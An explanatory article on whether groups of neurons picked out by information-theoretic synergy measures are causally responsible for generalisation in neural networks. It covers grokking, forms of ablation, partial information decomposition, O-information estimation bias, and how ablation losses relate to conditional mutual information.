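# Are sub-networks found by information measures causally responsible for generalisation?

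## What does it mean for part of a network to be responsible for generalisation?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It generalises when it gives correct answers on examples it was not trained on. Large networks have enough adjustable numbers to store their training examples outright, so it is not obvious why they generalise at all. This raises the question of which part of the network is responsible.

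Some researchers look for that part with information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) proposed that one kind of late generalisation comes from a group of neurons with high synergy, meaning that they jointly carry information that none carries alone. They offered preliminary evidence that such groups "may be causally related" to generalisation in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*. A claim like this can mean several quite different things, and the amount of evidence it needs depends on which one is meant.

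### Networks, memorisation and grokking

The simplest networks consist of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

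Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have attention heads. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, an attention head computes how much to draw from each of the other positions and brings in a mix of their information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that attention heads mostly move and combine information across positions, while layers of neurons mostly transform it and retrieve facts. A sub-network is any chosen subset of these neurons, heads or weights, and its complement is the rest of the network.

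Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the right answers on a training set. Researchers hold back a test set of other examples, which they never use to adjust the weights. A network can score perfectly on the training set by memorising, in effect storing the answer to each example, but stored answers don't help with examples outside that set.

Modular addition shows the difference clearly. Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 90 plus 10 gives 3. The numbers from 0 to 96 form 9,409 ordered pairs, of which *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used 1,882 for training and 7,527 for testing. A network that had only stored the 1,882 training answers would get about one in 97 of the others right by chance. Small networks often pass through a stage much like this. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer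 on half of the table for division modulo 97. It was almost perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. They named this late jump in test accuracy grokking.

Grokking is a good setting in which to look for a generalising sub-network, because the network generalises long after it memorises its training data. Researchers have already reverse-engineered one such network by hand. It adds using trigonometric identities, and according to Barez and colleagues, the mechanism for this develops gradually while test accuracy is still flat. But Clauw and colleagues object that such work takes too much human effort to scale, leaves room for subjective bias, and yields measures that fit only the task studied. An information measure needs a record of activations but no theory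 of how the network solves its problem, so a valid one would let a researcher find the important parts of a network whose algorithm nobody knows. Testing every subset of neurons is not feasible, because a single layer of 250 neurons, the size Clauw and colleagues used, has about 10^75 subsets.

### Taking a part out

The usual way to test whether part of a network matters is ablation, which means running the network with that part disabled and measuring how much worse it performs. To disable the part, the experimenter overwrites its activation while the network processes an input, and the later layers compute from the replacement value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) require the replacement value in a complete ablation to be statistically independent of the input, so that the later layers get no information about the input from that part.

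Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 2, 4 and 10 on the four inputs in a small data set, so its average activation is 4. The network is processing the input that produces the activation of 10, and a neuron in the next layer receives that activation through a weight of 0.5.

| Form of ablation | Replacement | Activation in the example | Contribution to the next neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 5 |
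| Zero | Always zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | The neuron's average over the data | 4 | 2 |
| Resample | Its activation on a randomly drawn input | 2, if the draw falls on the second input | 1 |

The original 10 is the average of 4 plus this input's deviation of 6. Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out for attention heads, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling keeps the value realistic but replaces this input's deviation with another input's (here −2).

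The choice among the three forms is partly a matter of taste. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) describes zero ablation as the most common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Thinking Sparks!* nevertheless uses zero ablation, because the versions of mean ablation that were feasible to run often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the network needs the heads under complete removal. All three forms can also do damage of their own by giving later layers combinations of values that never occurred in training.

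### Four claims in one phrase

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines circuits, the sub-networks that interpretability researchers study most often, as sets of components "causally responsible" for a behaviour. Applied to generalisation, the phrase conflates four claims: that the trained network needs the sub-network to generalise, that the sub-network is sufficient for generalisation without the rest of the network, that its role is specific to generalisation, and that the network came to generalise because the sub-network appeared during training.

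Take necessity first. Imagine a network that gets 98% of test examples right, and a sub-network of 40 neurons within it. Ablating the 40 brings test accuracy down to 20%. That looks decisive until someone ablates 40 random neurons from the same layer and accuracy falls to 80%, since losing any 40 neurons costs something. Li and Subramani therefore subtract the damage done by a matched control, a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

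necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the sub-network ablated) ÷ accuracy of the intact network

In the imagined case, this gives (80 − 20) ÷ 98, or about 0.61. A value near zero would mean that the sub-network matters no more than any other 40 neurons.

To test sufficiency, the experimenter instead disables the rest of the network and keeps only the 40 neurons active. If test accuracy is then 90%, the sub-network preserves 90 ÷ 98, or about 92%, of the original performance. Here too, the experimenter should run the same test on 40 randomly chosen neurons.

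Neither result implies the other, as a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, C. If C works only when both A and B are intact, A is necessary but not sufficient, because disabling either one breaks the behaviour. If C works when either one is intact, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B alone can support the behaviour. Real networks contain backup attention heads that behave rather like B in the second case. So a sub-network that can produce the behaviour alone may be one of several that can, and a sub-network that fails the necessity test may still produce the behaviour when the network is intact.

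Specificity is the claim that researchers most easily leave out. A sub-network that the network needs for everything is necessary for generalisation but not specific to it. Li and Subramani found circuits like this in five language models, each tested on six tasks. On most tasks, ablating a circuit built from whole attention heads and whole blocks of neurons did more harm than ablating a matched control, so necessity held. But under one of their two selection methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating circuits found for the other tasks. Under the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

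For generalisation, the obvious comparison is with training accuracy. Barez and colleagues calculate an ablation's specificity by dividing its effect on the behaviour of interest by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of controls. In the imagined network, test accuracy fell by 78 points. If training accuracy fell from 100% to 95%, the specificity score is 78 ÷ 83, or 0.94. If it fell to 20%, the score is 78 ÷ 158, or 0.49, and the sub-network supports performance on training and test examples alike. However, a network that has fully grokked may have discarded its stored answers and be applying the learned rule to training examples too. Ablating the rule would then ruin both training and test accuracy, and a true generalising sub-network would get a low specificity score. The comparison is therefore most informative at a point in training when the network can still answer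 both from memory and by applying the rule.

The remaining claim is that the network generalised because the sub-network formed during training. Ablating a finished network cannot establish this, because a part that was essential for learning to generalise may be gone by the end of training, and the network may come to depend on a part that played no role in that learning. Testing the claim requires intervening in training. Barez and colleagues give a language-model example involving induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. An induction head normally relies on a second head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model cannot form the pair. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues altered the attention computation so that it supplied the earlier head's contribution directly. This changed when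 the mechanism could form, and the timing of the associated ability changed too. One-layer models learned to use earlier text in their input to improve their predictions, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

Neurons can matter during training even if the finished network does not need them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examined neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. In the early and middle layers of the trained network, ablating the most selective neurons did less harm than ablating neurons in random order, so ablation alone would suggest that they were unimportant. But when a penalty suppressed selectivity in those layers from the start of training, the network ended up significantly worse. When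 the penalty was introduced after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the network learned about as well as usual. Suppressing selectivity from the start reduced accuracy on the training images as well as on held-out images, so this is evidence that early selectivity helps the network learn, but only weak evidence that it helps specifically with generalising.

Published work is often unclear about which claim it makes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. They rank evidence on three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From lowest to highest, these are: what goes together,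 what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in one particular case had someone intervened. An information measure computed from recorded activations is on the lowest level, and ablation is on the middle one. By their stricter usage, even necessity belongs on the highest level, because it is a claim about what the network would have answered on a given input. An average drop in accuracy supports a more modest claim about a set of inputs. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make the related complaint that none of the ten papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions under which the reported tests would support a causal conclusion.

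### The part and the property that picked it out

Even if a sub-network passes every one of these tests, the property used to select it may not explain why it matters. Removing the heaviest components of a car would take out the engine and stop the car. Weight would be a good guide to which components are important, but it wouldn't explain how the engine makes the car move. Similarly, neurons with high synergy might matter because they have large outgoing weights or because their activations vary a lot from input to input, and synergy might merely correlate with these properties.

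To test the property, an experimenter has to change it while leaving the neurons in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this for class selectivity, using a training penalty of the kind that Ranadive and colleagues later adopted. In one image classifier, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In another, reducing it by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on test accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network they tried worse. The neurons were all still working, so whatever they contributed to accuracy depended very little on their selectivity.

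No experiment of this sort has yet been done for synergy. Clauw and colleagues list as an open question whether synergy between neurons is necessary or sufficient for grokking, and they propose to study it by randomly disabling synergistic sub-networks during training. This would show whether training can succeed without those neurons, but it would leave some doubt about the role of synergy itself, because disabling the neurons also removes everything else they do. That doubt matters a great deal for the claim that synergy causes generalisation. It hardly matters to someone who only wants to locate the important parts of a network, since synergy could reliably mark those parts without being what makes them important.

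## How do information measures select a sub-network?

To find a synergistic group of neurons, a researcher has to measure how much information the neurons provide jointly, then make several practical decisions about how to select neurons from that measurement. Each decision can change which neurons are selected.

### Entropy and mutual information

In a simple example, two neurons, A and B, are each on for half of the inputs and off for the rest, independently of each other. The correct answer for each input, called its label, is "yes" when exactly one neuron is on and "no" otherwise. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR).

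Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Neuron A is on half the time, so H(A) is 1 bit. A neuron that is on for 90% of inputs has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "on" would usually be right.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For neuron A and the label Y, it is

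I(A; Y) = H(A) + H(Y) − H(A, Y)

where H(A, Y) is the entropy of the two taken as a pair. In the example, A and Y form four equally likely combinations, so H(A, Y) is 2 bits and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Knowing whether A is on doesn't help with the label at all. This is a stronger statement than saying that A and Y are uncorrelated. As Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, point out, mutual information is zero only if two variables are entirely independent, whereas correlation misses many curved relationships.

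Conditional mutual information measures what A adds for someone who already knows B:

I(A; Y | B) = I(A, B; Y) − I(B; Y)

Together, A and B determine the label, so they provide 1 bit of information about it. B alone provides none, so the conditional mutual information between A and the label, given B, is 1 bit. Scoring groups is useful mainly because ranking neurons by their individual information about the label would put A and B at the bottom of the list, even though the pair determines the label.

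### Splitting information into parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to do so, now called partial information decomposition. It splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts: redundant information, which either source supplies, information unique to A, information unique to B, and synergistic information, which only the pair supplies. Ordinary mutual information gives three equations:

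I(A; Y) = redundant + unique to A

I(B; Y) = redundant + unique to B

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Three equations generally cannot determine four unknowns, but in the XOR example they can, because A and B each carry zero information alone. If no part can be negative, the redundant and unique parts must all be zero, and the whole bit is synergy. In most other cases the researcher has to supply a redundancy function, which is a rule for calculating the redundant part. The equations then give the other three.

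For each possible value of the target, Williams and Beer's rule, I_min, takes the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B provide about that value, then averages the results. A simpler rule, minimum mutual information (MMI), takes the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y). One of Williams and Beer's examples shows how much the two rules can differ. The target takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Neuron A is on only when the target is 2, and neuron B only when it is 1. Each neuron alone carries 0.918 bits about the target.

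| Part | Bits under I_min | Bits under MMI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.585 | 0.918 |
| Unique to A | 0.333 | 0 |
| Unique to B | 0.333 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Total | 1.585 | 1.585 |

The synergy doubles even though the neurons are the same, because the three equations fix synergy minus redundancy at I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y). A rule that gives a higher redundancy therefore gives a synergy higher by the same amount.

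When A and B are independent and the target records the state of each, both rules also count 1 bit of redundancy, and the equations then produce 1 bit of synergy. This is odd because, intuitively, each neuron contributes its own bit and there is nothing to combine. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the problem and find no consensus. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that no rule can satisfy Williams and Beer's basic requirements, avoid negative parts and also give the intuitive answer in the recording example once there are three sources.

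### One number for a whole group

The number of parts also grows very fast. Two sources give 4 parts and three give 18, and Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, put the figure for nine variables at about 5 × 10^22. Nobody can calculate that for a layer of neurons. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, therefore introduced the O-information, which gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. It needs no redundancy function and no target. For n variables,

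Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all except Xⱼ)]

where the sum runs over the variables one at a time. A negative value means that synergy dominates, and a positive value means that redundancy does. Three bits are enough to show both.

| Three bits | H of each bit | H of each pair | H of all three | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third is the XOR of the other two | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 |
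| All three are copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1 |
| All three are independent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 3 × (1 − 2) = 0 |

A score of zero can mean that the variables are independent or that synergy and redundancy cancel out. For example, a group of six bits made up of one XOR triple and one unrelated triple of copies scores −1 + 1 = 0. The score also depends on group size. If ten bits are random except that the number of 1s among them is always even, they score −8, while three bits under the same rule score −1. A search that compares groups of different sizes can therefore favour large ones.

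"Synergy" also becomes ambiguous in groups of three or more sources. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three sources where any two together reveal the information but none does alone. This information is synergistic in the sense that it requires more than one source, yet it is still available after the loss of any one of them. The paper uses a separate quantity, vulnerability, to measure dependence on particular sources.

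### Two units over time

A language model writes one token at a time, so each attention head produces a series of values. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas et al., 2021) extended partial information decomposition to such series. For two units, information at each step can be redundant, unique to the first, unique to the second or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations across two consecutive steps. There are only 15 equations for these 16 unknowns, so the researcher again supplies the missing one by choosing a redundancy function.

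Only two of the 16 quantities matter here, and neither depends on labels. Persistent redundancy is information that each of the two units holds separately at one step and still holds at the next. Persistent synergy is information that only the pair holds, at both steps. Mediano and colleagues illustrate persistent synergy with two bits that change at random, except that they match at one step if and only if they matched at the step before. Neither bit alone predicts anything about the next step, but the pair predicts whether the next two bits will match, which is 1 bit of persistent synergy.

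### From a measure to a list of neurons

Three studies show how researchers use these formulas to select a sub-network. In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) selected neurons in small networks that classify handwritten digits. In 2024, the same researchers applied a similar method to grokking. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads in language models.

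| Choice | Clauw and colleagues, digits (2022) | Clauw and colleagues, grokking (2024) | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 20 neurons per layer | 250 neurons in 10 clusters | Attention heads |
| Number recorded for each unit | Value before the ReLU | Value after the ReLU | Length of the head's output |
| Score | O-information of neurons plus label | O-information of clusters | Persistent synergy and redundancy of pairs |
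| Search | All sets up to a fixed size, then one neuron at a time | All combinations of clusters | Average over each head's pairs |
| Selection | Lowest-scoring set | Lowest-scoring set | Heads with high synergy relative to redundancy |

The choice of units affects the answer. If a researcher treated neurons A and B from the XOR example as a single unit, that unit would carry the whole bit of information about the label, and the synergy would disappear. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) accept that the theory does not specify whether a "part" should be a neuron, a head or a layer. They ask researchers to justify their choice and to test whether the results hold under a different one.

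Next, each unit's output must be reduced to a single number. A head outputs a list of numbers at each token, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use the length of that list, the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a head outputs (3, 4) at one token and (−3, −4) at the next. These outputs are opposites, but both have length 5, so the recorded value does not change. The resulting scores therefore reflect how strongly heads write at each token rather than what they write, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It is also unclear which redundancy function they used. Their paper gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas describe the same analysis as using MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers.

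Estimating the entropies causes more trouble. The obvious method is to sort each neuron's activations into bins and count how often each combination of bins occurs. This loses detail if there are too few bins, and there isn't enough data to fill them if there are too many. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, simulated three independent variables with 50 bins each and 10,000 samples. The true O-information is 0, but the estimate was about −3.11 bits, more than halfway to the lowest possible value of −5.64.

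The error arises because there are too few samples for the number of bins. Three variables with 50 bins each have 125,000 possible combinations, and 10,000 samples can fill at most 10,000 of them. The estimated joint entropy of the three variables therefore cannot exceed log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, while the true value is 16.9 bits. The three-variable formula adds this entropy, so underestimating it lowers the score towards synergy. Underestimating the pairwise entropies raises the score, but by much less here.

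Estimates for variables that really are synergistic tend to err in the opposite direction, so a small sample makes synergy and independence harder to tell apart. In health data on 1,684 people, sorted into 10 bins, the most synergistic triple that Gehlen and colleagues considered medically relevant scored −0.69. Independent variables would have averaged −0.38 with the same number of people and bins. A standard correction for the bias replaced 14 of the 50 top-ranked triples. Searching thousands of candidate sets for the lowest score adds further error towards synergy, because the search tends to pick sets whose random errors point that way.

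Clauw and colleagues avoided bins in both of their studies. They used the Gaussian copula estimator, which Ince, Giordano and colleagues developed for brain imaging in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* (2016). It replaces each variable's values with their ranks, spreads the ranks along a bell curve, and computes entropies from the correlations between the resulting variables. This requires far less data than binning, because 20 neurons have only 190 correlations to estimate. But it assumes that pairwise correlations fully describe how the variables relate. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) proves that under this assumption all synergy among three variables comes from relationships between pairs, so the estimator cannot detect an XOR.

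In the full table of additions modulo 97, any two of the three numbers (the two inputs and their sum) determine the third, yet each pair is independent. The triple's O-information is −log₂ 97, or −6.6 bits, the lowest possible value for three variables with 97 values each. The Gaussian copula would estimate it as 0, because all three pairwise correlations are zero.

The copula can detect synergy that is closer to noise cancellation. Suppose one neuron's activation is a useful signal plus a disturbance, and another's is the disturbance alone. The second neuron reveals nothing about the signal by itself, but subtracting its activation from the first's recovers the signal. Neurons in a network trained on modular addition may well relate to one another in this way, so a copula-based score can still find some of their synergy, though it is likely to underestimate it. *Statistical Dark Matter*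 (2026) describes an experiment that generated data with relationships among three or more variables and then fitted models to it that had only pairwise relationships. The fitted models, including Gaussian ones, consistently had higher O-information than the original data, and so appeared less synergistic.

The labels in the digit study are another problem, because the copula requires variables that can be put in order, and the numerical order of digits is irrelevant to recognising their shapes. If the labels 0 to 9 went through the same procedure as the neurons, as the paper describes, the estimate treated a 3 as lying between a 2 and a 4.

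Scoring pairs keeps the calculation manageable, but as Riedl and Rosas note, it detects only synergy between two units. Averaging over pairs also hides how a head's synergy is distributed. Suppose each head has 100 partners. A head that shares 1 bit of synergy with one partner and none with the others averages 0.01 bits, while a head that shares 0.02 bits with every partner averages twice as much and ranks higher. The selected heads may also share most of their synergy with heads outside the selection, so heads with high average scores need not form a synergistic group.

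Finally, researchers have to choose how much of the ranking to include in the sub-network. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disrupted the top 25% of heads in one experiment and trained the top 50% in another. Taking the set with the lowest O-information avoids an arbitrary percentage, but it brings back the problem that larger sets can reach lower scores.

### Synergy about what?

Williams and Beer defined synergy as information about a particular target, so the amount of synergy depends on which target is chosen. In their three-value example, A and B have 0.333 bits of synergy about the target, but the original target and B have no synergy about A, because the original target alone determines whether A is on. Calling a group synergistic without naming a target therefore leaves unclear what the information is about.

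The O-information treats all variables alike, so a researcher can include the label as a variable or leave it out. Clauw and colleagues included it in the digit study and left it out in the grokking study. The scores for language models don't use a label either. They measure how the activity of two heads relates from one token to the next.

Even including the label does not turn the O-information into a measure of synergy about the label. Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, showed this by comparing it with the redundancy-synergy index. That index does have a target. It adds up what each neuron reveals about the label alone and subtracts what they reveal together, so a negative value indicates synergy about the label. The two are related by

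Ω(neurons and label) = index + Ω(neurons, given the label)

The last term describes how the neurons relate to one another among inputs that share a label. It can be large even if the neurons carry no information about the label, as these groups of three on–off neurons show.

| Group | Ω without label | Ω with label | Index | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron is the XOR of the other two, and the label is unrelated | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
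| The neurons are independent, and the label is "yes" when an odd number are on | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Each neuron is a copy of the label | +1 | +2 | +2 | 1 |

Without the label, a search for the lowest O-information would pick the XOR group, which carries no information about the task, over the independent neurons, which jointly determine the answer. Adding the label would rank the independent neurons first, but the XOR group would still rank above the three copies, even though each copy gives the answer by itself.

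A score that ignores the label is more informative about some networks than others. If a network has learned only modular addition, relationships among its neurons plausibly have a good deal to do with addition. Early in training, however, the same neurons also store memorised answers, and a score without the label cannot separate these from the learned addition. Such a score is even less informative about the task in a language model, where two heads might vary together because of punctuation or sentence length. Westphal and colleagues write that most synergistic functions are irrelevant to a given task. Their measure includes the target and gives extra weight to combinations in which the network's output and the correct answer tend to occur together.

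A neuron can carry information about the label without helping the network generalise. On training examples, neurons that have memorised the answers can carry as much information about the labels as neurons that compute them. Clauw and colleagues avoided this problem in the digit study by calculating their scores on test images. But this meant using the test labels to choose the neurons, so a fair measure of the chosen sub-network's accuracy would require images not used in the selection.

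## Can a measurement made without intervening predict what ablation will do?

Researchers compute information measures from recordings of an intact network. If they could use these measures to predict which ablations would do harm, they could skip most of the ablations. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) gives two counterexamples to show that no such prediction can be reliable in general.

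The first is a neuron whose activation closely tracks some variable but whose outgoing weights are all zero. It carries a lot of information about that variable, but ablating it doesn't change the network's output.

The second is a gate. Suppose one neuron carries a message that is 0 or 1 equally often. A second neuron, the gate, is independent of the message and has an activation of 0 on half of the inputs and −2 on the rest. A ReLU neuron in the next layer adds the two activations and produces the network's output. The output equals the message when the gate is at 0, but is always 0 when the gate is at −2, because the sum is then never positive. The gate carries no information about the message and adds none to what the first neuron carries. But zero ablation fixes the gate at 0, so the output always equals the message, and its information about the message rises from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

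A measure that includes an intervention can handle both cases. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes one that Ay and Polani proposed in 2008. Their measure sets one variable at random and calculates how much information the random values give about a later variable. The neuron with zero outgoing weights scores 0, because randomising it has no effect on the output. The gate scores 1 bit when the message is held at 1. But someone who can randomise a neuron could just as well ablate it, so this measure doesn't save any work.

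### Following a message through a network

Although no guarantee is possible in general, a purely observational measure might still work well in practice. Venkatesh and colleagues tested one that they call M-information flow, where M stands for the message. For neuron j in a layer, it is

flow of M through j = the largest value of I(M; Xⱼ | X_S) over all sets S of other neurons in the layer

where Xⱼ is the neuron's activation and X_S the activations of the neurons in S. The set S can be empty, so a neuron that carries information about the message by itself has a positive flow. So does a neuron that is informative only in combination with others, like each member of an XOR pair.

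Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, rejected a simpler definition that conditions on all the other neurons at once, because of cases like the following. Let Z be a coin toss unrelated to the message M. Two neurons both carry the XOR of M and Z, and two more both carry Z. The next layer can recover M from one neuron of each kind. Yet no neuron adds any information about M to the other three, because its duplicate is among them. The simpler definition would therefore find no flow of M at this layer, but would find it again at the next. Conditioning on each possible set of the other neurons and taking the largest value gives each of the four neurons a flow of 1 bit.

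The number of sets doubles with every neuron added to the layer, so the networks in the 2021 tests were tiny. Most tests used networks with three inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and a yes-or-no output. The researchers trained 100 of them on artificial data, each from different random starting weights. Two of the three inputs were informative about the label only for one of two groups, so a network's answers partly revealed which group an example belonged to. A network's bias was how accurately the group could be guessed from its answers.

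To estimate the flows, Venkatesh and colleagues trained separate classifiers to guess the label and the group from the hidden activations. If such a classifier is right 90% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no question, the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits about the answer. They then gradually shrank the outgoing weights of the neurons with the most information about the group relative to the label. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell by 2 points. When they instead started with the neurons that had the most information about the label relative to the group, bias rose. On census data, where the networks predicted income and the groups were men and women, shrinking weights at random gave results in between. The flows therefore helped to identify which neurons to target to reduce bias.

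Predictions for individual connections were much less reliable. The researchers scored each connection by multiplying a neuron's flow by the size of the connection's weight, then compared this score with the effect of deleting the connection. On the census data, the correlation between the label score and the loss of accuracy was 0.77 for connections into the hidden layer but only 0.11 for connections out of it. On the artificial data, the figures were 0.35 and 0.20. Some of this correlation may come from the weights alone, since a connection with a large weight is likely to matter whatever information it carries. The experiments on whole neurons avoid this problem because they ranked neurons without using weights.

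The largest network had five hidden layers of six neurons and classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The correlation between information flow and loss of accuracy never exceeded 0.19, and in the last two hidden layers it was indistinguishable from zero. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection hardly matters in a network this large. The estimator may also have contributed. To save time, they switched to one based on correlations, which had given very poor estimates on the artificial data because it misses curved relationships. Pruning groups of neurons or connections still reduced bias faster than accuracy, so the flows were better at guiding large edits than at predicting the effects of small ones.

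### The least that an ablation can cost

Gutknecht and colleagues ask a narrower question: how much information about the label do the later layers lose when one neuron is ablated? This has an exact answer. Let X be the activations of a whole layer, Y the label and X₋ⱼ the activations of every neuron in the layer except j. The vulnerability of neuron j is

vⱼ = I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ) ÷ I(X; Y)

The vulnerability of neuron j is the share of the layer's information about the label that is available only with neuron j. It conditions on all the other neurons, which is the right choice for ablation because they remain afterwards, although Venkatesh and colleagues rejected it as a way of tracking a message. If three neurons are copies of the label, each has a vulnerability of 0. If the label is the XOR of three independent neurons, each has a vulnerability of 1, so the shares in a layer can add up to more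 than 1.

The proof that vulnerability measures the loss takes three steps.

1. Ablation replaces Xⱼ with a value R that is independent of the label and of all the activations. The later layers receive X₋ⱼ and R.
2. Since R is independent of everything else, it adds no information about the label, even in combination with X₋ⱼ. The ablated layer therefore carries exactly I(X₋ⱼ; Y) bits about the label.
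3. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(X; Y) = I(X₋ⱼ; Y) + I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ). The ablation has removed the last term, which equals vⱼ × I(X; Y).

In terms of the uncertainty that remains about the label, this gives the ablation identity:

H(Y | ablated layer) = H(Y | X) + vⱼ × I(X; Y)

where H(Y | X) is the entropy of the label minus the information that the intact layer carries about it. The identity is the same for zero, mean and resample ablation, as long as the resampled value comes from an input drawn at random. Nor can the later layers make up the loss, because processing a signal cannot add information about where it came from. Amplifying the surviving neurons, for instance, recovers nothing.

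A result known as Fano's inequality converts lost information into errors. Suppose that there are K classes and that the network gives the wrong answer with probability p. Someone who sees only its answers is uncertain about two things: whether the answer is wrong, which is worth at most h(p) bits, and, if it is wrong, which of the other K − 1 classes is correct. Here h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Hence

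h(p) + p log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(Y | X) + vⱼ × I(X; Y)

For error rates up to that of random guessing, the left side grows with p, so the right side sets a minimum error rate.

If ten classes are equally common and a layer fully determines the label, the layer carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and H(Y | X) is zero. Ablating a neuron with a vulnerability of 0.1 removes 0.332 bits. At an error rate of 3.5%, h(p) is about 0.22 and p log₂ 9 is about 0.11, which sum to roughly 0.33. So no network could get below about 3.5% error from the remaining activations, however well its later layers were trained.

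The true minimum error is often much higher than the one Fano's inequality gives. If the layer without a certain neuron cannot distinguish 4s from 9s but still identifies every other digit perfectly, one fifth of the images have 1 bit of uncertainty each, which averages 0.2 bits over all images. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error of 1.9%, but even the best possible guesser would be wrong on half of the 4s and 9s, or 10% of all images.

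The minimum also applies to the error rate after ablation, not to the increase in error. If the intact network already had an error rate of 4.5%, a minimum of 3.5% would not guarantee that ablation raised it.

### From one neuron to a sub-network

The same proof works if a set of neurons S replaces the single neuron. The share of information lost is then I(X_S; Y | X₋S) ÷ I(X; Y), where X₋S is the activity of the complement within the layer. For two neurons, 1 and 2, the chain rule splits the numerator into two parts:

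I(X₁, X₂; Y | rest) = I(X₂; Y | X₁, rest) + I(X₁; Y | rest)

The first part is what the layer would lose if only neuron 2 were ablated. The second is what it would then lose if neuron 1 were ablated too. Individual vulnerabilities can't simply be added up, because neuron 2 is no longer there to duplicate or complement neuron 1's information. In the example with two copies of Z and two of Z XOR the message, each neuron has a vulnerability of 0 for the message, yet ablating both copies of Z destroys all the information about it. The sum can also be too high. If the label is the XOR of just two neurons, each has a vulnerability of 1 bit, but ablating both loses only 1 bit in total. The most vulnerable neurons are therefore not necessarily the most damaging set to ablate.

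The sufficiency test ablates the complement instead, which leaves I(X_S; Y), the information the sub-network carries about the label by itself. In information terms, a sub-network is therefore necessary to the extent that its information about the label is missing from the complement, and sufficient to the extent that it carries all of the layer's information about the label.

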